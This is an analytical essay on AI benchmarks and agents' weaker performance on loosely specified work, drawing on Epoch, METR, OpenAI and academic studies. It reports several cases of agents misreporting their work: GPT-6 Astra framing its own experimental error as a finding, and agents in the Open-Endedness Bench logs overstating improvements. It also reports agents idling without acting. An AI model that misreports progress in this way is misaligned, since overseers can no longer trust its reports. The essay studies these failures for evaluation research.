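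When GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set the limit on how much text they could produce too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. An automatic test might well have missed this mistake, because the code did what GPT-6 Astra had written it to do. To catch it, the agent needed to notice for itself that the experiment no longer measured what it was supposed to.

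In a graphic design task, Claude Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a chart too crowded to read easily, while an Epoch designer made a simple, clean one. However, Epoch had dropped a more basic chart-making task from the evaluation because Claude Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Dropping tasks that models have mastered makes progress look slower than it is. Adding one perfect score to 11 tasks with an average of 65% would raise the average to about 68%.

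Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the employee standard, not even the two in the title, which had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Eleven tasks at one research organisation are too few to show how models would do in other jobs. Epoch's staff also wrote the rubrics and know their own preferences, which is realistic for an employer but makes the results hard for outsiders to reproduce.

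### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgment

METR measures AI agents by the length of the tasks they can do. For METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its researchers recorded how long skilled people took to finish a range of software and reasoning tasks, and found that these times strongly predicted whether a model would succeed. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%. If $h$ is the 50% horizon, a simple curve for the probability of success on a task that takes a person time $t$ is

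$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{b}},$$

where $b$ is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. With $b=0.86$ and a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the 80% horizon is only 8 hours.

METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested abilities that matter for automating AI research, adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that the best models could complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing roughly tenfold each year.

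The results were much worse on tasks that call for judgment. In one, models had to design a new test of AI systems that METR could use in its own research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of these designs useful. Yet it also reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and other new models were "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Presumably a design can meet a minimum standard without being useful.

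In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The people's better results show that the task was not impossible. But there is no answer key for the quality of a philosophical argument. If the standard is the judgment of human experts, a model that disagrees with them for good reasons will lose points.

The full title of METR's update adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is that comparing models with people takes a lot of skilled work. If three people each attempt a 40-hour task, METR needs 120 hours of work to get one data point, and it needs tasks longer than a model's horizon to find where the model starts to fail. Faisal notes that most of the human times in the new set of tasks are estimates. There are also too few judgment tasks to show how quickly models are improving at them. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology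 Review that such tasks are much harder to study, and especially to quantify.

Even the older measurements are less exact than they look. METR's original analysis treated the average time of the people who succeeded at a task as a precise figure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis in several ways. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. So the speed of improvement on these tasks is fairly certain, but the claim that a model can do "a week's work" is not.

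### Benchmark tasks and assigned work

OpenAI has compared how its agents perform on benchmarks with how they perform on jobs its employees give them. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defined this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and decided which ideas and results to pursue.

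OpenAI published a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), on 18 November. According to Newsroom America, it found that OpenAI's models did worse on employees' tasks than on the easier and more checkable tasks in METR's original set. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents in the follow-up completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

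These figures do not fit neatly with the idea that agents struggle mainly where success is hard to define. Checking a training run can require judging whether something looks wrong, while inference code has measurable goals such as speed and correct output. Some assigned work is difficult even when it is clear what the employee wants.

Ramez Naam, an author and investor, thinks the difference between benchmarks and real work is enormous. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compares the 80% horizons implied by METR's chart with those from internal data at OpenAI and Google. Faisal reports that the internal horizons were only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, while the estimates from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam attributes much of this gap to selection. A benchmark needs tasks that a computer can mark as passed or failed, which leaves out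 much of the mess of ordinary work.

One weakness of the comparison is that an 80% horizon is very sensitive to tasks that nobody could have completed. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks, but an employee may well ask an agent to fix code that is not broken or find data that do not exist. If a share $q$ of all tasks is impossible, a model must succeed at $0.8/(1-q)$ of the rest to reach 80% overall. The table applies this to the model in the earlier example, whose 50% horizon on possible tasks is 40 hours.

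| Share of impossible tasks | Success needed on the others | 80% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 80% | 8 hours |
| 10% | 89% | 3.6 hours |
| 15% | 94% | 1.6 hours |
| 19% | 99% | 15 minutes |

If 19% of tasks are impossible, the 80% horizon falls by a factor of about 33, even though the model is just as capable. If more than 20% are impossible, the model has no 80% horizon. In an addendum, Naam replies to an objection about impossible tasks, and his figure for OpenAI already includes an adjustment. Still, a few percentage points more or fewer impossible tasks change his ratios so much that they are poor evidence of how much worse agents are at real work. OpenAI's finding that agents are worse at real work does not depend on these ratios.

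### A workplace without a task

The agents discussed so far all had at least an assignment. *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) studied agents given a workplace but little or no instruction. The researchers built four sets of files, each modelled on a recurring job in public services: dividing a city budget that residents vote on, planning hospital wards, compiling a college course catalogue, and monitoring rivers. Experts in each field checked that the files were realistic. The files contained problems for an agent to find, such as reviews awaiting a decision, gaps in the data, and unfair allocations that could be found only by comparing two documents. The researchers knew how each problem should be resolved.

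Nothing in these workplaces changed unless the agent changed it, so an agent's actions could not be reactions to new events, such as a colleague's reply or a deadline. Ten models each had up to 50 turns per run, in which they could list, read and write files, run simple programs, or finish. Three of the prompts left the task entirely open, such as "Do what you want." Another asked for a short summary of the files. Later runs used the prompt "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." One model had been replaced by a newer version by then, so the figures for this prompt cover only the nine models that stayed the same.

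| Prompt | Runs in which the agent read the records | Runs in which it produced something or set itself a task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three open prompts | 96.9% | 18.7% |
| "See what needs doing" | 90% | 19% |
| Write a summary | 50.0% | 86.0% |

With the open prompts, agents spent most of their turns exploring, and about a third of that exploration was rereading files. In 80.3% of runs, they ran out of turns or time before writing anything. Only 9.3% of runs produced a file with checkable content and no errors.

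Doing nothing is a reasonable response to "You have no assigned task", so the result for "see what needs doing" is more informative. A new employee given this instruction would probably look for problems and start on one. The agents named at least one of the planted problems in 59% of runs with this instruction, but worked on one in only 3.1%.

Some of this inaction may have been caution. In 32.4% of the runs with open prompts, the agent wrote in its reasoning that it needed an instruction. The experiment gave it no way to ask anyone, so Kozachek and Srivastava had to count these runs as inaction. In public services, an agent that waits for instructions may be safer than one that changes a hospital's staffing plan on its own. But in 51.7% of runs, the agent wrote nothing and cited neither a need for instructions nor a wish to leave the files alone.

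Claude Sonnet 4.5, the replacement, did the most work but also made the most serious mistakes. With the "see what needs doing" prompt, it worked on a planted problem in 87% of its runs and wrote a file that contradicted the records in 35%, for example by giving a wrong budget figure. Apertus, a Swiss model with 8 billion parameters, produced something in 90% of its runs with open prompts, but over half of all those runs yielded only generic filler. The researchers' university used the test to choose an assistant for admissions advice. It picked Mistral Small, which wrote very little, because none of its files were filler or contradicted the records.

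A clear instruction did not guarantee good work either. In half of the runs with the summary prompt, the agent did not read the records, although some agents may have taken a "summary of the files" to mean a list of them.

Most of the ten models were small or old by late-2026 standards, and none was among the leading ones, so the percentages are weak evidence about the best current agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5's much higher rate of useful activity suggests that more capable models are less passive. The experiment's strength is that it kept the files and tools the same while changing the instruction, so the instruction must explain the large difference in results between asking for a summary and asking the agent to see what needs doing.

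### Problems that people had already stated

AI has been very successful at solving mathematical problems that people have already stated. In 2026 it settled some of the most famous open problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, and the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Bernhard Riemann published his hypothesis in 1859. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offered $1 million for a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, issued an official description in 2000 that lists four precise statements and asks for a proof of any one of them.

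These successes show that systems that depend on a specified goal can still do extremely difficult work. Nobody told the systems how to find the proofs. A long proof also requires deciding which intermediate statements are worth proving, so the systems must have set themselves many smaller problems. A mathematician can judge an intermediate result by whether it helped reach the final goal, but there is no comparable check on the choice of that goal. A conjecture proves fruitful when other mathematicians build on it, which can take decades, so Wei's verifier's law implies that posing fruitful conjectures is especially hard to train for.

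The self-play systems described earlier provide the best evidence about invented problems in mathematics. Without guidance, they tended to invent artificially complicated theorems. They were much smaller than the leading models, which may invent better ones.

OpenAI sorted the work its researchers give to coding agents into six categories, from deciding what to do to communicating results. Long Yue (2026), writing for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports that agents' activity increased in all six between January and August 2026. It increased most in code for research and infrastructure, where agents produced 198,200 more tokens (pieces of text) per researcher per day. High-level planning, such as deciding what to do or whether to stop, remained a very small share of their output.

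But that share is a poor measure of ability. A decision to stop an experiment takes one sentence, while the code to run it may take thousands of lines. The share also depends on what researchers choose to hand over, and they may prefer to keep the interesting decisions for themselves.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, describes how Ethan Mollick, who writes about the use of AI, asked Claude Fable 5.2 to do the most impressive thing it could, to start a profitable business, and to carry out original academic research. Mowshowitz calls the research "actually interesting and useful". This is a counterexample to the claim that current models need a detailed specification to do worthwhile work. It is much weaker evidence that they do such work reliably, since someone who reports on a handful of striking requests is likely to leave out dull results.

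### Explanations for the gap

Agents might do worse on loosely specified tasks for reasons that have little to do with defining problems, such as lacking information that employees have. *Read and Ignore* tests this best because it compares the four workplaces with an almost empty set of files. The workplace files helped agents much more when they were given an explicit task than when they had to find one. With an explicit task, the files raised the share of completed runs from 64.8% to 83.7% and cut the average number of turns from 25.7 to 16.1. With open prompts, the share of runs that produced something rose only from 16.0% to 18.7%.

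Epoch gave its models about as much context as a new employee would have, which should also have reduced the problem. But the people who wrote the rubrics had worked there longer. An experienced designer knows which charts colleagues have rejected, so Patel's argument about company-specific knowledge applies here.

Task length is a less convincing explanation. In 2025 METR thought agents often had the skills for single steps but struggled to string many together. By late 2026, agents could work for long stretches if the goal was clear. Mantell and Stewart describe a test in which models play Slay the Spire, a strategy game, by clicking on the screen for long periods without help. GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its games at the basic difficulty but only 17% at the hardest, where top players win an estimated 85%, so clear goals do not make every long task easy. Models also did worse than people at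 scoring philosophical arguments, which is presumably a short task.

Another possibility is that employers have stricter standards than benchmarks, which would help explain why a model with a high score may be unable to take over a job. If a piece of work has to meet ten requirements and a model meets each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all ten only about 60% of the time. But strict standards do not explain why models in Epoch's test did worse on open-ended tasks, because they also had to meet every item on the well-defined ones. The rubrics for open-ended tasks could have been harsher. Epoch could check this by having employees do all 11 tasks and grading their work without knowing who did it.

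Agents may also be bad at defining problems because they have had little practice. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three measures that concentrate on programming and mathematics, where laboratories can check answers automatically and have focused their reinforcement learning. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, which tested models without external tools, a setup laboratories had not concentrated on. However, there were too few early data to rule out an acceleration there. If lack of practice is the main cause, the weakness may be temporary. Training with rubrics and judges, as in SCOPE and J-Zero, is one way to provide that practice.

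Agents' weakness at defining problems is still part of the best explanation for their poor performance on loosely specified tasks. The clearest cases are GPT-6 Astra's misreading of its own experiment and the needless code edits in the study by Gloaguen and colleagues. In both cases the agents had the information they needed, and the tasks were not unusually long. But it is uncertain how weak the best models are at defining problems. Epoch and METR tested strong models on tasks that differed in many ways besides how well they were specified, while Kozachek and Srivastava changed only the instruction but used weaker models. A better experiment would give the best agents the same job both as a one-line request and as a full list of requirements, and let them ask questions.

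### High scores and modest economic effects

Hong and colleagues connect these results to what they call a productivity paradox, in which AI passes one benchmark after another but its effect on the economy seems to grow more slowly. Like other critics, they blame this gap on easily graded tasks and training for the test. They add that benchmark designers often choose tasks that separate new models from old ones, without considering what a job requires.

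The time spent checking adds to the delay. Suppose a report takes an employee four hours to write. If a model writes a draft that takes one hour to check and two to fix, the employer saves one hour. If a better model halves the time spent fixing, the employer saves two hours. Once the work is reliable enough that nobody has to check it, the employer saves all four. Much of the benefit therefore arrives only when quality passes that threshold, as happened at Epoch with basic charts.

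The Remote Labor Index, an early benchmark of paid work, gave an extreme example of the difference between test scores and finished jobs. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields. According to a reader's comment on the article by Hong and colleagues, the best agent in 2025 completed 2.5% of the projects to an acceptable standard and GPT-5 completed 1.7%, although GPT-5 scored 57% to 58% on a broad set of cognitive tests. Of the failures, 45.6% were below professional quality and 35.7% were incomplete or in an unusable format. Models have improved so much since then that these scores are useful only as history, but the reasons for failure resemble those that Epoch found a year later.

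Slow adoption by companies could also hold back the economic effect, since reorganising work around a new tool takes time, but it cannot explain the results at Epoch or METR, which gave models tasks and graded the output. It also doesn't fit OpenAI, where agents did some kinds of work much better than others even though adoption has been extremely fast. Long Yue reports that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's agents did 3.1 working days of work for every day that its researchers worked, and the median researcher used more than $600 worth of computing on agents each day.

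People who choose the task and supervise the work can benefit from an agent long before it can replace them. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which researchers had eight hours to speed up a program for training a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. METR had fixed both the task and the measure of success, so this figure applies to carrying out research and doesn't measure any benefit in deciding what to investigate.

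### Is the gap closing?

Agents are getting better at loosely specified work. In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch, had AI agents attempt some of his own tasks, an experiment that Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* proposes repeating regularly. The agents failed all of them, though Ho predicted that this would change by the end of the decade. Eight months later the best models met 65% of Epoch's requirements, and one kind of chart no longer needed a person to make it. The two sets of tasks differed, so the comparison shows the direction of change better than its speed. Models also improved on METR's evaluation-design task, going from clearly inadequate to borderline within a year.

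Performance on well-specified tasks has also improved quickly, so the gap between performance on the two kinds of task may not have shrunk. Naam calculates that the ratio of METR-based horizons to OpenAI's internal ones roughly tripled between June and October. Impossible tasks could distort this trend as well if they made up a rising share of employees' requests, and employees may well give agents harder and vaguer jobs as they come to trust them more. A constant share would not explain a widening gap, because the 80% horizon on all requests would still grow in proportion to the model's horizon on possible ones.

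## Which tasks would be meaningful tests

Researchers built most existing benchmarks to rank models, and a ranking does not show whether the top model is narrow, or in what sense. Many benchmarks also have faults that make the ranking hard to trust.

### Audits of existing benchmarks

In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the others could not easily tell whether a difference in scores was due to chance. About a third of all the papers (32.4%) included a comparison with people.

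Tasks were often chosen haphazardly. Of the benchmarks, 12.3% relied entirely on data that were easy to get, and another 27.0% did so in part. Only 17.1% drew any of their tasks at random from a defined set. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score does not predict how well it would do with awkward ones.

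These figures describe what the papers reported. A benchmark can be valid even if its makers offered no evidence, but other people then have little reason to rely on it.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied saturation in 60 text benchmarks. If $s_1$ and $s_5$ are the best and fifth-best scores, written as fractions, and the test has $n$ items, their index of saturation is

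$$S=\exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{\text{SE}}\right)^2\right],\qquad \text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}.$$

An index near 1 means chance could easily explain the gap between first and fifth place. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or higher, which Akhtar and colleagues count as high.

That share depends heavily on the use of $\sqrt{n}$ in place of the $n$ in the usual formula for the standard error. Akhtar and colleagues used the square root so that a few enormous tests would not dominate the results. Suppose a test has 400 items and the top five models score between 86% and 90%. Its index is 0.86, which makes it highly saturated. With $n$, the index would be 0.05, and the test would seem to separate the models well. The order of the benchmarks from most to least saturated changes much less, so it is more reliable than the share.

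Benchmarks built by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Hiding the test data made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks hid it, too few to show that hiding it is useless. Tests built by experts can still become saturated. Akhtar and colleagues give ARC-AGI as an example of a lasting one, but models have since nearly solved its first two versions. Saturation on a valid test can mean that models have mastered the task, so it is not always a fault.

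Epoch AI has begun reviewing individual benchmarks. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart announced four new reviews, which rated one benchmark "Verified" and three "Flawed". Four other benchmarks provided too little information to be rated. An earlier review covered OSWorld, which is meant to test whether AI can use a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Epoch AI found that about 15% of its tasks needed only typed commands, and that scripts could replace much of the clicking in another 30%. About 10% of the tasks had errors that made them invalid. Many instructions were also ambiguous, so a score partly reflected how well a model guessed what the task writer wanted. That ability is worth testing, but an OSWorld score does not separate it from skill at using a mouse.

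Even on a sound test, the same model can get very different scores depending on how it is run. Epoch AI found that SWE-bench results vary by up to 15 percentage points with the software around the model, The Decoder reports. On a set of science questions, the open model GLM-4.6 scored around 80% through some companies' servers and below 40% through others.

### Six criteria

The arguments about narrowness suggest what a better test would need.

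- The tasks should be unfamiliar to the system. Chollet's point was that developers can buy skill at a familiar task with enough training.
- The designers should state which population of tasks interests them and draw a sample from it. This would answer Raji and colleagues' complaint about samples of convenience.
- The agent should have to settle part of the goal for itself, or the test cannot detect dependence on specification.
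- The result should take account of how much experience and money the agent used.
- The designers should fix the standard of judgment before they see any results, as the organisers of common tasks do.
- The score should predict performance on something outside the test.

GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of office work, shows how hard it is to sample tasks properly. According to Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us*, GDPval's designers started from the nine industries that contribute most to the US economy, chose 44 occupations that people do largely on computers, and had experts write 30 tasks for each. This defines the population of tasks much more clearly than most benchmarks do. But the designers also used language models to help make the tasks harder, and it is unclear how closely the tasks still resemble ordinary work.

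Prediction is hard to establish for a different reason. A new test of "judgment" could predict success at work simply because it ranks models by general capability, as dozens of cheaper tests already do. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts two checks from psychology to 56 benchmarks. A test should agree with other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). The second check is hard for language model benchmarks to pass, because scores on nearly all of them rise together.

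Not everybody needs all six criteria. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) suggests starting from what one wants to know. Its questions include whether AI can do a whole job, whether it can learn on the fly, how far reinforcement learning generalises, and whether AI can come up with new ideas. An employer who wants to know whether AI can do a whole job doesn't need unfamiliar tasks, because a model that practised the job for the equivalent of a thousand years is just as useful as one that picked it up in a day. A researcher interested in learning needs to tell those two models apart, but can use tasks that nobody would pay for.

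### Open goals and cheap grading

Tasks that leave part of the goal to the agent take much more work to grade. If the agent may choose the question, nobody can write the answer key in advance, and a grader has to judge both the question and the answer. Most designers avoid such tasks. In Bean and colleagues' review, 81.3% of benchmarks used exact matching to score at least some answers. Epoch AI describes using complex benchmarks to predict job automation as "searching under the streetlight".

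Automation works well for writing new test questions as long as a program can compute the right answers. In *Automating Benchmark Design*, Dsouza, Vishwakarma and colleagues (2025) had a language model adjust the settings of a puzzle generator, such as board size and the number of moves to track. A second model attempted the puzzles, and the first used the results to choose better settings. After ten rounds, the difficulty was typically within 5 to 13 percentage points of the target. Replacing questions that no longer test models well takes little work this way. But the method, as tested, needs answers that a program can generate, so it is little help when the hard part is deciding what to ask.

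Expensive grading also means fewer items and less precise scores. If three experts each spend four hours grading a piece of work at $100 an hour, each piece costs $1,200 to grade, and $60,000 pays for 50 pieces. For a model that succeeds half of the time, the 95% margin of error is then about 14 points either way, compared with about one point for 10,000 automatically graded items. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes a further trade-off: a test with items of very different difficulty covers a wide range of ability but is noisier because it has few items at each level. A designer with only 50 items can hardly accept more noise.

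One way to reduce the cost is to submit AI work to existing judges. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) points to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria they used for contestants. It suggests that AI could also try to publish a law review article or win a short-story contest. AI companies did not write the standards these institutions use. However, a test needs more than one success, and the institutions may not welcome several hundred entries from one model.

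Checking is also getting cheaper. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how well language models find errors in studies of public policy. The first reasoning models found about 30% of them, and by July 2026 the best found 99%. The lowest price of finding half the errors fell about 90-fold in a year. These figures don't count false alarms, so a checker that objected to everything would score 100%. More importantly, a study without errors can still answer a question that interests no one. Cheap checkers can therefore do part of the grading, leaving experts to judge whether the question was worth asking.

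### Five designs

The table compares five kinds of test by the first five criteria. It omits prediction because there is little evidence on that for any of the tests.

| Design | Unfamiliar tasks | Stated population | Agent settles part of the goal | Experience or cost counted | Standard fixed beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Battery based on human cognition | Partly | Yes, a list of abilities | No | Little | Yes |
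| New games | Yes, at first | Seldom | No | Often | Yes |
| Unsolved problems | Yes | Partly | Only the route to it | Time limits | Partly, if judges assess proofs |
| Record of an inquiry | Depends on the task | No | Partly | Little | Yes |
| Whole job or business | Seldom | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes, for a business | Partly |

### Batteries of human abilities

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a definition of AGI based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, psychologists' most widely used account of how human mental abilities are related. Their battery covers ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory, long-term memory and visual processing, each weighted at 10%. This meets Raji and colleagues' demand that a test of general ability should follow from a theory. The separate scores are more informative than the total, in which good mathematics could make up for a lack of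 long-term memory.

However, the theory describes people. Psychologists arrived at the list by observing which test scores go together in people, and a short test is useful because people who score well on it also tend to have abilities it doesn't measure. We can't assume the same of a language model. GPT-5 scored 57% or 58% on the battery in 2025 but could finish hardly any of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, so a model can score respectably on mental abilities and still fail at almost all complete projects. These scores are also weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

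Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, argue that attempts to define levels of AGI leave open which tasks should count and how to sample generality. They add that human intelligence often shows most clearly when goals conflict and information is incomplete, whereas benchmarks mostly reward performance on well-specified tasks. A set of tests with clear instructions can reveal gaps in the range of tasks a system can do and, if it includes memory tests, some weaknesses in learning, but it cannot show whether the system depends on having its tasks well specified.

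### Unfamiliar games

New games test learning well because their designers can invent rules that no model has seen. ARC-AGI-3 covers learning within one short game, and the best score on it is now 100% in an adapted harness. EBR-bench tests whether a model improves by repeatedly playing a long, campaign-style board game. In August 2026, Epoch AI wrote that models played it reasonably well from the start but had learned little, if anything, from repetition. That was before GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, so newer models may do better, though working out a game's rules and improving over repeated plays may be quite different abilities.

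A designer can also keep the game secret. Epoch AI has a set of puzzles, much like chess problems, from a game it does not name. Models have improved at these puzzles although developers probably never trained them on that game, which suggests that their reasoning carries over to some unfamiliar tasks.

Testing a model on a game's sequel is an easier way to check how much it relies on prior knowledge. Slay the Spire is nearly a decade old, and models' training data includes a lot of writing about it. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 35% of its games at the hardest setting of the new sequel, compared with 17% in the original. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, and top players win about 95% of games there, so the higher win rate does not mean that the model plays the sequel better. But it does suggest that the model relies on more than memorised advice.

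In all of these games, someone other than the player decides what counts as winning. An ARC-AGI-3 player has to discover the goal, but that goal was set in advance. An agent could therefore get a perfect score and still depend entirely on others to specify its goals.

### Unsolved problems

The answer to an unsolved problem cannot be in the training data. *OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contains 82 such problems from the research literature, 46 in mathematics and 36 in theoretical physics. Each comes with its background, assumptions and the progress so far. An agent has up to 12 hours and no internet access. Four AI models then judge whether it has solved the problem or made partial progress.

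GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 14.0%, and the other six models scored between 2.4% and 7.0%. Astra's score ranged from 11.0% to 18.3% depending on the judge, and all four judges agreed on only eight of its solutions. Recognizing when a proof is incomplete matters a great deal if there is no answer key, and the judges flagged exaggerated claims in at most seven of Astra's 82 submissions, compared with 25 to 76 for GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model.

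All four judges were also contestants. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the two OpenAI models the highest marks of any judge and the other five models the lowest. It may be the best at spotting gaps in proofs, or it may favour arguments that resemble its own. Astra came first with every judge, so it leads whichever explanation is right, but its score of 14.0% depends on which one is. Li and colleagues say that independent experts need to check the solutions, and that future versions should include human researchers for comparison.

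The percentage is also hard to interpret because nobody knows how many of the problems can realistically be solved. The set includes Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742. One judge accepted eight of Astra's physics solutions but only one of its mathematics solutions. Li and colleagues attribute part of this difference to the broad, long-standing conjectures among the mathematics problems.

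*FrontierCS* (Mang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) does not need judges, because a program can score any attempt at its 156 computing problems, none of which has a known best solution. In one problem, which is to pack irregular blocks into the smallest possible grid, a human expert filled 87% of the grid and GPT-5 filled 47%. These scores are a year old, and the human lead is partly due to how the problems were selected, because Mang and colleagues accepted a contest-style problem only if the expert's solution was much better than the best model's. The benchmark can measure later progress, but its first results cannot show how often people outperform AI.

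Both benchmarks state the problem clearly and leave the method entirely to the agent. They test research ability after somebody has decided what to research.

### The record of an inquiry

If nobody knows the right answer, a test can examine how the agent worked. Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Endedness Bench*, take the log of an agent's research and separate what it did from what it wrote. A language model picks out the agent's predictions, beliefs and experiments, and it has to support each with an exact quotation, which a program checks against the log. Only the result of an action that the agent really carried out can support or refute a claim. Most scores then follow one rule:

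$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{opportunities taken}}{\text{opportunities offered}}.$$

In one run, for example, 33 of the agent's 59 checks (0.56) changed the status of something it had written down, and it read and judged the results of 30 of its 62 experiments (0.48). Its score for experiments was the average of these two shares, 0.52. Other scores measure whether its beliefs rested on evidence, whether it repaired or explained ideas that failed, and whether it cheated.

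Shi and colleagues applied the method to 119 existing runs on 12 tasks, including chip design and training language models. Judging by the logs, only 16% to 29% of the agents' claimed improvements were real. This is a serious weakness that a final score can easily hide, since an agent may falsely report progress many times and still finish with a good result.

The scores are less reliable for comparing companies' models. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.08 for experiments and GPT-5.5 scored 0.51, but Shi and colleagues explain that models score low on this measure when their logs omit their reasoning. An agent may have had a good reason for an experiment that its log doesn't show. The method also doesn't rate the importance of the question, so a careful study of something trivial can score very well.

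### Whole jobs and businesses

Complete jobs include the messy details that other tests remove. Import AI (2026) reports that the best success rate on the Remote Labor Index, which consists of freelance projects, rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. Progress is fast, but the best system still failed more than four out of five projects. However, a client has usually described what to deliver, so these projects are more fully specified than much of an employee's work, including the tasks that Epoch set its models.

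Running a business is a much more open-ended task. At Andon Café, a real café that an AI agent owns and operates, the agent has to deal with whatever comes up, and customers don't follow a rubric. Epoch AI expects more tests of this type, perhaps as repeated case studies rather than conventional benchmarks.

A single business is a weak test because it provides only one data point. Suppose that a competent manager keeps a café open for a year 80% of the time and a poor manager 50% of the time. If an AI's café survives, the odds that the AI is competent rise by a factor of only 1.6. If five out of five cafés survived, the odds would rise about tenfold. Profit also depends on location, staff and how many people visit out of curiosity about an AI café. A test would need many businesses, with human managers randomly assigned to similar ones, and would take years to detect a modest difference,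 by which time the model would be obsolete.

### A test in which the agent chooses the question

A smaller test could still leave the central decision, what to investigate, to the agent. It would give the agent a dataset, a budget and a single instruction to find out something worth knowing and report it.

The designers would first define a population of datasets, such as all those that a list of public agencies will release over the next six months. They would draw 40 at random, ten each from health, transport, education and ecology, and obtain them before release. A model then could not have read the findings, and the designers could not pick data that suited a particular system.

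Each dataset would support open tasks, in which the agent chooses the question, and assigned tasks, in which a specialist supplies a question and a list of requirements. Every attempt would start from scratch, with $500 for computing or extra data and one week to finish. The agent could write to an official at the agency, as an employee could. Without that option, an agent with good reason to ask a question would look passive, which was a problem in Kozachek and Srivastava's experiment.

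The comparison group would be 80 experienced analysts, each assigned at random to one dataset and one version. They would have the same budget and the same official to write to, but no AI agents. For both groups, the designers would record the time and money spent and publish them next to the grades.

An assistant would put all the reports into one format, and three specialists would grade each without knowing who wrote it. They would also guess whether the author was a person or an AI, so the designers could check whether the grading was blind. The specialists would assess the question before seeing the answer, because a striking result can make a question seem better chosen than it was. They would then rate the report's usefulness from 0 to 10 on a scale the designers had published in advance. Experts will disagree. Bean and colleagues' reviewers reached an average agreement of only 0.52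 on multiple-choice questions about papers, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Some checks would not need specialists. The designers could hold back a third of each dataset and repeat the analysis on it, since a pattern that disappears there was probably a coincidence. Software could compare an agent's claims with its log, as Shi and colleagues do, and search for errors in the statistics.

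Let $O$ be the average grade in the open version and $S$ the average in the assigned one, with subscripts for agents and people. The main result is how much more the agents lose than people do when nobody supplies the question:

$$G=(S_{\text{agent}}-O_{\text{agent}})-(S_{\text{human}}-O_{\text{human}}).$$

Suppose agents fall from 7.5 to 5.0 and people fall from 7.2 to 6.4. Then $G$ is 2.5 − 0.8 = 1.7. If the standard deviation of $G$ across datasets is 3, 40 datasets give a standard error of 0.47 and a 95% interval from about 0.8 to 2.6.

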